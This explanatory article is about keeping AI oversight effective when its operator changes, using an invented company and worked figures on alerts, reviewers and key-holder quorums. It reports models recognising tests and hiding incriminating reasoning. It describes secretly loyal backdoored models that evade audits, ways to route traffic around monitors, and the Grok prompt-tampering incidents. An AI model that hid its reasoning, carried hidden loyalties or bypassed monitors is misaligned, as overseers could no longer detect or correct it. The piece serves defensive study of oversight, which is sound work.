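# Robustness of AI oversight to changes in who operates it

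## What AI oversight consists of and who operates it

AI oversight means monitoring an AI system while people use it and intervening when it causes harm or seems about to. The companies that run large language models (systems trained on text that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer) do this with software and staff. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe, so a company can have monitoring software and a review team without having effective oversight.

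*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which mostly finds and corrects failures afterwards or sets policy. Companies use both, and both depend on the same oversight infrastructure, which consists of monitors, logs, access controls, shutdown mechanisms, and review procedures.

The operator of that infrastructure is the person, team or body able to configure it, run it or switch it off at a given time. (Some AI companies use "operator" differently, to mean a business customer.) A safety effect is a specific result that the oversight exists to secure, such as every use of the model being logged. A safety effect can be lost while the same programs keep running on the same servers, if someone with the operator's powers changes a setting, moves the staff or stops reading the alerts.

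### One request and the controls it meets

An imaginary company, with figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy, rents out a language model over the internet. Customers make 10 million calls a day to the model, each consisting of one request and its reply. An automated monitor flags 120 of those calls, about one in 83,000. Forty engineers have production access, which lets them change the live system, and five key holders approve changes to the monitor. One morning, a programmer at a client firm asks the company's coding agent to find out why a payment program keeps failing, and gives the agent a login to the firm's servers.

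The access controls act first. They check the account and determine which model, tools and safeguards the request will get. Real companies vary these settings from customer to customer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. By contrast, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes customers who pass a manual check and then use models without the real-time filters. So whoever keeps the list of accounts decides which customers the later safeguards apply to. At the invented company, that might be a sales team or any engineer who can edit the list.

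One common type of monitor is a classifier, a model that scores text for signs of a particular harm. Anthropic can run several at once on a live conversation, each for a different harm. Another type scores an agent's written reasoning and actions for steps that nobody authorised. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), every external use of Astra that involves tools passes through a monitor of this type. After an alert, OpenAI may ask a user of ChatGPT or Codex, its coding tool, to review the action before the agent continues, whereas a task that came in through the programming interface stops. Having the customer as the human reviewer is sensible when the agent has strayed from its instructions, but it would be useless against a user who wants the harmful action. OpenAI has separate safeguards against that kind of misuse.

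An operator can alter a monitor by changing its scoring model, the score at which it raises an alert, its list of exempt accounts, or the routing that sends traffic to it. If the invented company requires the five key holders' approval only for changes to the monitor's own code and settings, any of the forty engineers can still route a customer's traffic around it.

The log stores the request, the reply, the agent's commands and the monitor's score. Slower checks then run over this record, and Anthropic expects that they can outperform the real-time classifiers because they have more time and computing power. Engineers with write access to the storage can edit or delete entries, and whoever sets the retention period determines when old entries are deleted. Part of the record may be held outside the company. On a support page, Anthropic advises customers who use its models through Amazon's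 Bedrock service to turn on their own storage for prompts and replies, and suggests that they also add a moderation filter and an internal human review system. Two firms that rent the same model can therefore have quite different oversight, with different operators running part of it.

The 120 flagged calls go into a queue for human reviewers. It is hard for outsiders to establish how much of such a queue people read. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a generic AI developer using published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. At this developer, automated monitors flag cases, a filter discards some and summarises the rest, and a small team reads a minority in depth. They cite an April 2026 Anthropic risk report, according to which roughly thirty summaries a week were reviewed for the company's internal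 use of one model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly describes human review during training as covering only part of what the developers' monitors flag. A manager usually has the most power over this stage, and sets the number of reviewers, their guidelines and how much of a conversation they may open. These decisions don't change the monitor, so at the invented company they don't require a key holder.

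The last component is the shut-off, which can mean blocking one reply, stopping the agent, suspending the account or withdrawing the model. Suspension is routine. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The operator therefore holds the power to restore access as well as to cut it off. Carlucci and colleagues list a stop command that arrives too late as a separate hazard, and trace it to slow decision procedures or to a warning that sat in a queue. They also noticed that the public documents name someone who can authorise a wider internal deployment but nobody who can narrow one.

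For four safeguards, Carlucci and colleagues found the mechanism that enforces the policy but could not find anyone whose job is to write it. These safeguards are access control, the list of commands an agent may run, automated tests for security-relevant code changes, and the sandbox that confines the agent. They note that the companies may have such people internally. Even so, an outsider cannot tell whose departure or replacement would change the policy.

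### The same software with a different effect

Suppose the invented company's monitor gives every call a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alert at 0.8. An operator who raises the threshold to 0.9 might cut alerts from 120 a day to 50. The software would be the same, but a manager who looks only at the alert count would see an improvement.

Exemptions are harder to spot. If the operator exempts a customer with 5% of the traffic, 500,000 calls a day go unmonitored. If alerts are proportional to traffic, the daily count falls from 120 to 114. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 11 either way (the square root of 120, if alerts arrive independently), so nobody watching the daily total would notice the drop. A third setting controls whether the monitor can intervene. OpenAI ran safeguards in "observation-only mode" during a simulated test of whether its models would cheat, which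 is reasonable in a test. On live traffic, a monitor in that mode would record harm without stopping it.

Oversight also includes the people who review alerts. Suppose 120 alerts arrive each day and a reviewer needs 24 minutes to handle one properly. Each reviewer can handle 20 in an eight-hour day, so keeping up takes six reviewers. If a budget cut leaves only two, they can read 40 alerts a day and leave 80 unread (2,400 a month), or they can clear the whole queue by spending eight minutes on each alert. Clearing the queue looks better in the records but may well be worse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues more generally that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and that the volume of work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds expert understanding.

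Oversight also depends on whom the reviewers report to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends shifts, so that overseers can rest, and separate roles, so that reviewers never gain from an approval. A reorganisation that put the review team under the head of sales would undo that separation without any change to the software. Overseers would then probably be responsible for preventing harm without having the means to do it, a situation Gaube and colleagues warn about.

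Oversight can weaken without bad intent. Carlucci and colleagues describe a pattern they call correlated control drift, in which permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of work grows. Each adjustment is sensible by itself. But one group of people sets the permissions, alert thresholds and review rules under the same pressure to get work done, so safeguards that should back each other up loosen together. The pattern is plausible, but so far it is a deduction from public documents. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and did not confirm that it occurs anywhere.

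Oversight can also weaken because the model has changed, even if the operator, settings and staff stay the same. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The report draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to erode unless developers intervene. Much of this oversight depends on chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes while it works, which monitors can score. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, counts more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. As an example that is already visible, it says that models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Consistent with the report, OpenAI later found that Astra controls its chain of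 thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information there, although it also broke safety restrictions less often in the company's evaluations.

This kind of loss affects diligent operators as much as careless ones, and the remedies are mostly changes to how developers build and train models. Taylor lists preserving text-based reasoning and keeping the most informative monitoring signals out of training. Both causes apply when a company upgrades its model. A monitor tuned to the old model may work poorly on the new one from the first day, and someone has to be responsible for retuning it.

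### Four changes of operator

A change of operator is any shift in who holds the operator's powers or in whose interest those powers are used. The smallest such change is one employee acting alone. The organisation and its rules stay the same, but one of the forty engineers uses legitimate access for a private purpose, as when somebody at xAI changed the instructions of its Grok chatbot without authorisation in 2025. The employee can do damage quickly, but the colleagues are all still there, and most of them would object if they knew.

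Oversight changes hands more slowly when people leave, teams merge, or a company breaks up a safety group, as OpenAI did with its superalignment team in 2024. The formal powers pass to whoever fills the post next, if anyone does. Knowledge is passed on less reliably. A new head of monitoring may not know why the threshold is set at 0.8, or that an exemption from last spring was supposed to last a week. Policies without a named owner are especially vulnerable to these changes, since no successor inherits them.

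New leadership or a new owner can change the purpose of the procedures while leaving every employee and procedure in place. The five key holders are a good defence against a rogue engineer, but they are employees, so a new chief executive can instruct them to approve a weaker monitor and replace any who refuse. The records would then show a properly approved change. Such rules constrain people inside the company far better than whoever controls it.

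The last change is that an outside party runs the model, whether a customer, a state or a thief. A customer may run it in its own environment with its own filters and reviewers, or with none. A state that takes over the company acquires a working monitor, the staff and the logs, which record in detail what every customer asked. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, gets the model without the monitor, staff or logs. Anthropic lists weight theft as one way an attacker could get around its safeguards, but considers it unlikely. A stolen model is in a similar position to an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to run. Manheim and Homewood observe that developers of open-weight models generally have no oversight once others deploy them, and that users can remove built-in controls by further training.

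Manheim and Homewood also ask operators to reassess oversight whenever the use of a system changes. In their example, the designers of a self-driving car assumed that a passenger could take the wheel in heavy rain, but a family then uses the car to transport children. The car and its software work as before, but there is no longer a passenger who can take over. The same check applies when the operator changes. At the invented company, it would start with the six reviewers, the forty engineers and the five key holders, and with who can dismiss them.

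## Deciding which safety effects must survive which change of operator

No company can protect every safety effect against every change of operator, so it has to choose, and to write each choice down in a form that somebody can test. "The monitor must be robust" is no use for this, since nobody could tell whether the company had failed to meet it. A testable requirement has four parts:

- the safety effect
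- the change of operator that it must survive
- whether the company must prevent a breach, detect it or only be able to reverse it
- the longest acceptable time before somebody detects it

At the invented company, one requirement might be that if any of the forty engineers routes a customer's traffic around the monitor, someone outside that engineer's team finds out within four hours. To test this, the company asks an engineer to do it with a dummy account, without warning anyone else, and measures how long it takes someone outside the team to notice.

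### Prevention, detection and reversal

Prevention means the operator cannot make the harmful change. It suits harms that are quick and permanent, but it also blocks people who have a good reason to make the same change, such as an engineer repairing a broken monitor at night.

Detection leaves the action possible and relies on somebody responding, so it matters who gets the warning. An alert about the chief executive does little good if it goes to their deputy.

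Reversal is the weakest of the three. If an operator raises the alert threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, a colleague can change it back in a minute, and if the log has kept the calls, the company can find the alerts it missed. But the company can't undo what customers did with the replies in the meantime, and it can't restore the log if someone deletes the only copy.

The company should set the time limit according to how much harm it will tolerate. If it exempts the customer with 5% of the traffic, for example, it misses about six alerts a day, or one every four hours. The limit should then be four hours if the company will accept about one missed alert. With a limit of a month, it would miss about 180.

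The limit determines which checks are fast enough. The daily alert total normally varies by about 11, so it would take roughly two weeks of averaging for a drop of six to reach twice the random error of the average. Watching the total could therefore meet a one-month limit but not a four-hour one. Comparing calls billed with calls scored would show a gap of about 83,000 after four hours, as long as the engineer can't edit both counts.

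It also helps to specify what kind of failure the requirement covers. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) borrows three categories from information security: confidentiality (keeping the weights and data secret), integrity (keeping the system free of secret or unauthorised modifications) and availability (keeping it running). It argues that the market rewards availability and that confidentiality is getting some attention, but that integrity has no comparable framework of threats and security levels. Stealing a model is a failure of confidentiality, while tampering with a monitor is a failure of integrity. The paper's definition of integrity doesn't settle the case of a new chief executive who openly orders a weaker monitor, because that change isn't secret and the company's own rules authorise it. A requirement meant to cover that case therefore has to name the safety effect that must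 survive.

The table gives one requirement for each of the four changes of operator at the invented company. A real company would have several per row.

| Change of operator | Safety effect | Prevent, detect or reverse | Longest time to detection | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the forty engineers acts alone | Every customer call reaches the monitor | Detect, then reverse | 4 hours | An engineer routes a dummy account around the monitor |
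| A reorganisation moves or cuts the review team | A reviewer spends 24 minutes on each alert | Detect, then reverse | 1 week | Someone outside the team compares reviewer hours with alerts |
| A new chief executive or owner takes over | People outside the company know when it weakens the monitor | Detect | 1 day | All five key holders approve a weaker monitor, and the company's leaders tell nobody |
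| An outside party, here a thief, runs the model | The weights never leave the company's data centre | Prevent | 1 hour, for the investigation | A hired team tries to copy out a dummy file of the same size |

In the second row, a cut from six reviewers to two leaves 560 alerts unread after a week. Clearing them later would take one reviewer 28 working days, which is slow but feasible. In the third row, the test assumes that all five key holders cooperate, since they answer to the new leadership. The fourth row requires prevention because detection would come too late. If the weights fill one terabyte, someone could copy them out over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes.

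### When the leaders are the threat

The third row is a mild version of a threat that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to very advanced AI. They examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. They mainly suspect leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, the same people whose orders oversight staff would normally follow.

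Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. Advanced AI could replace those people with systems that are openly loyal to one leader. In one of the report's scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical constraints as well, but management objects that these would reduce productivity. Without those constraints, the system will carry out harmful but legal instructions, which could include building a hidden loyalty into the next model.

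That hidden loyalty is the second danger. A chief executive could tell an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation could do the same to its successors, and a military could eventually buy one of them. The third danger is exclusive access. A few people could keep the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy for themselves. Executives might demand unmonitored access, arguing that it makes them more productive or reduces legal liability. At the invented company, this would be one more exempt account. At 1,000 calls a day, it would be 0.01% of traffic and would not be noticeable in any alert total.

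In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that secretly controlling 10% of military AI systems could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups succeed by convincing soldiers that everyone else has already accepted them. If he is right, keeping most systems uncompromised would be a poor safety effect to aim for.

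In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small language models a secret loyalty by training them to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already seemed to hold extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger the behaviour, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Auditors who could only converse with the models found nothing unless they knew who the politician was. Even then, the best of five standard techniques succeeded in only 17% of attempts. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could pick out poisoned examples, though less precisely when they made up only about 3% of the data.

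These were small models with a narrow loyalty, and the experiment didn't test methods that examine a model's internals. Still, a requirement such as "no model we release has a secret loyalty" means little if the people testing the model can't see the training data.

### What Forethought proposes

The report recommends that developers forbid AI systems from helping with coups, both in the documents that describe how a model should behave and in contracts with governments. Systems that do AI research should refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a hidden loyalty. Outside auditors should have access to the models' internals, training data and training code. Developers must also maintain security against even their most senior executives, for example by giving different teams control of different stages of development and having several people review all code.

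Developers should also take a fingerprint of the weights (a short number that changes if anyone alters the file) straight after training and store it in several safe places. A red team, which plays the attacker, should try to obtain a model without safeguards and to insert a secret loyalty. Developers should give several independent parties access to the model's capabilities and information about those capabilities and computing use.

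Governments should require these measures through procurement, regulation and legislation, and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. They should buy military AI from several providers, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup. The report also advises against merging AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

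Many of these proposals are still far from being requirements. "Robust against senior executives" specifies a change of operator but no safety effect or time limit. The fingerprint comes closest, because the holders of the stored copies will notice any change to the weights at their next comparison. Detection therefore takes no longer than the interval between comparisons.

### Assumptions and objections

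The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as cyber offence, weapons development and strategy. The report describes such AI as far beyond the systems of April 2025. Open and secret loyalties become dangerous only if governments and armies also rely on such systems. The argument does not assume that there is only one leading AI company, that the country is a democracy, or that developers know how to make AI do what they intend.

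The report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. But it argues that a government can't unilaterally change the terms of service for AI it buys, that other powerful people would resist losing information or influence, and that safeguards are harder to justify removing when they impose little burden. It also suggests that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. The point about terms of service is weak against a government that takes over the supplier. The point about opportunism is more useful, because it makes even modest obstacles worthwhile.

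Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, also objected that a company able to build a secretly loyal model should worry that the model is deceiving the company too, and that an executive with a comfortable life might not accept a one in twenty chance of that. Davidson replied that the company could train the model to pass outsiders' weaker tests while keeping sophisticated tests that the model had never learned to pass. But he agreed that a plotter would need to deploy the model widely and quickly, which executives who fear losing control of AI would hesitate to do.

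Davidson also thinks a company would struggle to keep hidden control over the hundreds of different AI systems an army would use. The company would have to worry that somebody might test an old copy of a model years later with better methods. He therefore suggests that companies deposit a copy of their weights somewhere safe, with fingerprints to show that it matches the model in use. This would deter a company's leaders more than a head of state, who can install loyal systems openly and claim a legal right to do so.

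AI systems that always enforce the law could also freeze today's law in place. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal separation from Britain. Davidson accepted that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. He tentatively suggested that AI could predict how judges acting in good faith would decide. The rules of oversight likewise need a legitimate way to change.

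Davidson, when asked, put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". He reasoned roughly that there might be two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which would give 16%, and then wondered whether the figure should be higher because there is more than one route. The estimate is enough reason to take the threat seriously, but it is too rough to calculate how much a company should spend on it.

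### The limit set by weights and hardware

No design can guarantee that a model always runs under oversight. The monitor, the log and the access controls are separate programs from the model, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it without them. Refusals the developer trained into the model stay in the weights when they are copied, but further training can remove them, as with open-weight models. Forethought's report treats this as an unsolved problem even inside AI companies, where technical staff routinely retrain models for legitimate research.

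Encryption helps against a thief who lacks the key, but not against a leadership that holds the key or kept an unencrypted copy from training. So nobody can promise that a copy will stay monitored or that its uses will be recorded, and the original developer can't recall it. The company can still write requirements about what happens around the copy.

One option is to look for missing evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes compute accounting, in which the work an operator declares must add up to the total capacity of its chips. Suppose the invented company has 1,000 AI chips, or 24,000 chip-hours a day. If its records, including idle time, account for only 22,800, the equivalent of 50 chips may have been running something undeclared all day.

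Individual records could carry more detail. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also proposes receipts showing that particular safeguards were in place while a model was in use, so a missing receipt would be a warning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates the search for deleted or hidden records from checking whether the surviving records are accurate.

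The declared and actual amounts of computation rarely match exactly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that an operator declares as 10^25 arithmetic operations, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeated some steps to save memory. The declaration omits a third of the operations for an innocent reason, but a dishonest operator could give the same explanation.

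Other checks rely less on the operator's word. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an outside party fingerprint and timestamp all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would then have to show that its declared work matches that traffic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a sensor that measures the electric current a chip draws. The sensor detected all 188 episodes in which hidden training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, if the operator secretly trains a model while the outside party records what normal work looks like, the sensor can later miss hidden training without any sign of trouble.

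The current sensor also detects less than the invented company needs. It distinguishes training from ordinary use, so it could expose someone who was retraining a model to remove its refusals, but a copy that answered requests without a monitor would probably look like permitted work. All these methods cover only known hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that such checks reveal nothing about data centres outside the scheme.

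Legal sanctions can deter unmonitored use even where nobody can prevent it. They work best against a customer or new owner with assets and a reputation to lose, and worst against an anonymous thief or a state that controls the courts. Physical control of hardware is more direct, because a separate company that owns the data centre can cut the power. That protection lasts only while the model needs more chips than the new operator can find elsewhere.

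### Which effects justify the cost

Protecting against one employee takes fairly little work. If the invented company makes 30 changes a week to the monitor's settings, routing and exemptions, and a second engineer needs 20 minutes to check each one, the checks take ten hours a week. Protecting against the leadership requires someone the leadership can't instruct or dismiss, and outsiders are slower. If an outside body took two days to approve each change, engineers would soon use emergency access for routine work. According to Forethought's report, rules that greatly reduce productivity are harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeking leader to remove, so too much protection can weaken oversight.

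Since nobody knows the probability of a hostile leadership, it makes more sense to sort effects by what a leader could gain from a breach and whether anyone could repair the damage. On that basis, four effects at the invented company justify protection against its own leaders:

- the weights stay where they are
- no model has a secret loyalty
- every use of a model without safeguards is on record, including use by executives
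- outsiders learn of any large cut in monitoring

The last of these also covers a new owner cutting the review team to save money, which is much more ordinary than a coup. Telling an outside body about such changes, without needing its approval, might mean sending two notices a month.

The exact alert threshold, the exemption of a single small customer and the wording of the reviewers' guidelines need protection only against one employee. Leaders have legitimate reasons to change all of these, and the company can correct most mistakes later by scoring the old calls again. It can do this only if the log survives, so the log needs stronger protection than the settings of the monitor that writes to it.

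## Dividing the power to change or switch off the controls

Any of the invented company's forty engineers can route a customer's traffic around the monitor alone. The usual remedy is to give fewer people that power and require them to act together. This works against a rogue employee but does little against a boss whom everyone involved obeys.

### Least privilege, separation of duties and dual authorisation

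*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of computer-system safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes least privilege (control AC-6), which means that people and programs get only the access their tasks require. Organisations should also review privileges periodically, because someone who changes jobs may no longer need the old access. Suppose only eight of the forty engineers need to edit the routing, and each engineer has a 1% chance of going rogue in a given year. The chance that at least one engineer with editing access goes rogue that year is 33% if all forty have it and 7.7% if only the eight do.

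Separation of duties (AC-5) splits a sensitive task so that nobody can both propose and approve it. NIST also wants different people to manage access and audit records, since someone who did both could grant themselves access and then delete the evidence. It warns that these conflicts can span several systems. At the invented company, an engineer with access to both routing and billing could exempt a customer and then alter the count of calls billed, so that comparing calls billed with calls scored would not reveal the exemption.

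Under dual authorisation (AC-3(2)), also called two-person control, a command runs only after two authorised people approve it, so a rogue engineer needs an accomplice. If the eight engineers go rogue independently of each other, the chance that at least two do so in the same year is 0.27%. Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, is likewise based on collusion being much less likely than misconduct by one person. It requires agencies too small to separate the roles to compensate, for example with more auditing. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

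The 0.27% figure covers only malice. A second approver who signs without reading the change, assuming that the first has read it, adds no scrutiny. Carlucci and colleagues call this problem diffusion of responsibility and list it among the ways that oversight can fail.

NIST applies similar rules to logs. AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when they detect this. Optional additions let only a subset of privileged users manage logging and require two people to approve moving or deleting records. At the invented company, that subset should exclude the eight engineers who edit the routing.

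The catalogue lets each organisation choose which commands need approval from two people, so a company can comply with AC-3(2) while applying it only to commands that hardly matter. For AI oversight, the list should at least include commands that change the alert threshold, the exempt accounts, the routing or the log's retention period, and commands that switch between observing and intervening.

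### A system that blocks unreviewed code

A two-person rule also needs something to enforce it, or an engineer in a hurry can skip it. Google (2019) described an enforcement check for Borg, the system that runs Google's software across its data centres. The check is meant to stop employees, or attackers using an employee's account, from reaching user data on their own. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how it works:

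1. An engineer writes a change, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it.
2. An isolated build system turns the source code into a program. It signs a certificate that lists the source, the build settings and a fingerprint of the result.
3. When someone tries to start the program, Borg's central controller checks whether it meets the policy for that service.
4. If it does, the controller issues the credentials that the program needs to identify itself to other services. Otherwise the program doesn't start, even if the person starting it has permission to run the service.

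Settings supplied at launch go through the same review as code. Changes to the policy do too, because otherwise an engineer could relax the policy and then deploy whatever they liked. At least once a day, another process checks running programs against the current policy and notifies the service's owners if one doesn't comply.

The check has exceptions. Services without access to sensitive data can have a looser policy or none, and in rare cases a service can opt out of blocking if its owners justify it. Google considers the iterative development of machine-learning code poorly suited to human review before deployment and uses other controls for it. An AI company does a lot of this work, so it could not copy the whole design. The daily check may also send its warning to the same service owners who broke the policy. This is Google's own account of its system, which aims to stop people acting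 alone, not to constrain Google's management.

At the invented company, a similar check would stop an engineer from launching the monitor with an unapproved threshold of 0.9. It might not protect the list of exempt accounts, because if the monitor reads that list from a database while it runs, an engineer can add a customer without deploying anything. To prevent that, the company would have to move the list into the reviewed settings or put a separate two-person check on the database.

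### The Grok prompt changes

A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation, can have the same weakness. Editing it can change the model's replies to every user without changing the weights. In 2025, xAI twice blamed unapproved edits for the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok.

xAI let users see Grok's prompt, and in February users of the social network X found a new instruction in it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was not involved, and that the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out.

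Babuschkin concluded that the system was working as it should. The system did catch and reverse the change, because users read the prompt, but nothing had prevented a single employee from changing what a public chatbot would say about the company's own chief.

The second change came on 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised modification directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes.

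This time users noticed the replies themselves, and some, including a New York Times journalist, posted screenshots. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem ended after a few hours. The company did not say who had made the change or how they had bypassed the review.

xAI made three promises in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

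xAI's record of publishing its system prompts is mixed. In July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) found public edits to the prompt for Grok 4, then xAI's newest model. But when xAI explained a spate of antisemitic replies that month, it blamed a prompt containing a sentence that Willison could not find in the published history. He noted that xAI updated the published prompts by hand and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), published in November, still credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text for several Grok products. The prompts were still on xAI's GitHub page in September 2026, although a published prompt may differ from the one in use.

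The other two promises are harder to check from outside. A public list of edits doesn't show whether an employee could still bypass the review, and xAI didn't describe the new checks in its statement. The commitment would have been more useful if xAI had specified what blocks an unreviewed prompt from going live and who can override the block.

Both changes were also unusually easy to notice. In February users could read the offending line, and in May the change produced strange replies in public. If an engineer at the hypothetical company exempted a customer from the monitor, the replies would look normal and nobody outside the company would see the setting, so the company can't count on its users to catch the exemption.

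### Splitting a key with secret sharing

Review by one colleague suits the thirty or so routine changes a week at the invented company. For a rare and serious step, such as decrypting a stored copy of the weights, the company may want agreement from a quorum, meaning k out of n key holders. Secret sharing enforces this mathematically by splitting a key so that any k holders can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

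A two-out-of-three example with small numbers shows how it works. The secret is 7. The person who sets up the scheme picks a random number, here 5, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 5x, with all arithmetic modulo 17 (which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17). Each holder gets one point on the line:

- f(1) = 12
- f(2) = 17, which leaves 0
- f(3) = 22, which leaves 5

The secret is the value at x = 0. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can find the secret. The value goes from 12 to 0 between the first two points, a change of −12, which equals 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from the first point gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7.

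A single share reveals nothing about the secret. The holder of 12 knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 12, and for every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one slope fits. For a quorum of three, the scheme uses a parabola instead of a line, because three points determine a parabola. Real systems replace 17 with an enormous prime number so that nobody can guess the secret.

The basic scheme doesn't catch a dishonest holder. If the second holder claims to have 1 instead of 0, the change becomes −11, or 6 modulo 17, and the first two holders recover 6 instead of 7. They could discover the error by asking the third holder. The line through the first two holders' claimed points gives a third share of 7, but the third holder has 5. The mismatch shows that a share is wrong, but not who lied.

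A larger problem is that whoever combines the shares then has the whole key and may keep a copy, as may the person who created it. For changes to the monitor, it is usually better for the software to count separate signed approvals, each valid for one specific change, so that approving one change doesn't give anyone a key that could authorize another.

### Choosing the quorum

A quorum can fail through capture or lock-out. In capture, an attacker obtains enough approvals through bribery, threats, deception or stolen credentials. Lock-out happens when too few key holders are available to approve a legitimate change. Requiring more approvals makes capture less likely but lock-out more likely.

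Suppose that each of the invented company's five key holders has a 5% chance of being captured and a 10% chance of being unavailable, independently of the others. If three must approve, the attacker must capture at least three. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, so the chance of capturing exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Adding the chance of capturing four or five brings it to 0.12%. If nobody is captured, the chance of a lock-out, which requires at least three holders to be unavailable, is 0.86%.

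If four must approve, the probability of capture falls to 0.003%, but the probability of lock-out rises to 8.1% because two absences are now enough to cause it. The last column of the table adds a 2% chance that one superior controls all five.

| Approvals needed | Capture, holders independent | Lock-out | Capture, with a possible common superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% | 24% |
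| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 4.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% | 2.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 2.0% |

If the holders are independent, requiring four approvals instead of three cuts the risk of capture by a factor of almost 40. If one superior might control them all, the same change only cuts the risk from 2.1% to 2.0%, and the company is still locked out nearly ten times as often. Even requiring all five approvals doesn't bring the risk below 2%, because someone who controls every holder can meet any quorum.

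The quorum can also depend on the direction of the change. Pausing a dangerous model is urgent, so the company could let any one key holder do it and require three to restart the model. Lock-out would then almost never delay a pause, but there would be a 23% chance (first row) that at least one captured holder could stop the service for no good reason. A pause that ends after a day unless three holders confirm it would limit the damage. Carlucci and colleagues also point out that a false alarm can make people less willing to issue or obey the next stop command.

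### Who appoints the key holders

Since the common superior accounts for nearly all the remaining risk, who appoints the holders matters more than how many there are. Suppose the chief executive appoints two of the five holders, and three separate outside bodies appoint one each. In the 2% case, the chief executive controls two keys and has a 14% chance of getting the third from the three independent holders. The total risk of capture under three of five falls from 2.1% to 0.4%. The risk of lock-out stays at 0.86% if the outsiders are as easy to reach as employees, but they may be harder to reach.

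Suppose instead that the board of directors appoints one of those three. A new owner who replaced both the chief executive and the board would then control three keys and could approve anything, even though this arrangement looks just as independent while the chief executive and the board disagree. The company should therefore group the holders by whoever could ultimately give them orders, and keep every group smaller than the quorum. When approval takes three of five keys, nobody should control more than two, including keys a buyer of the company would acquire.

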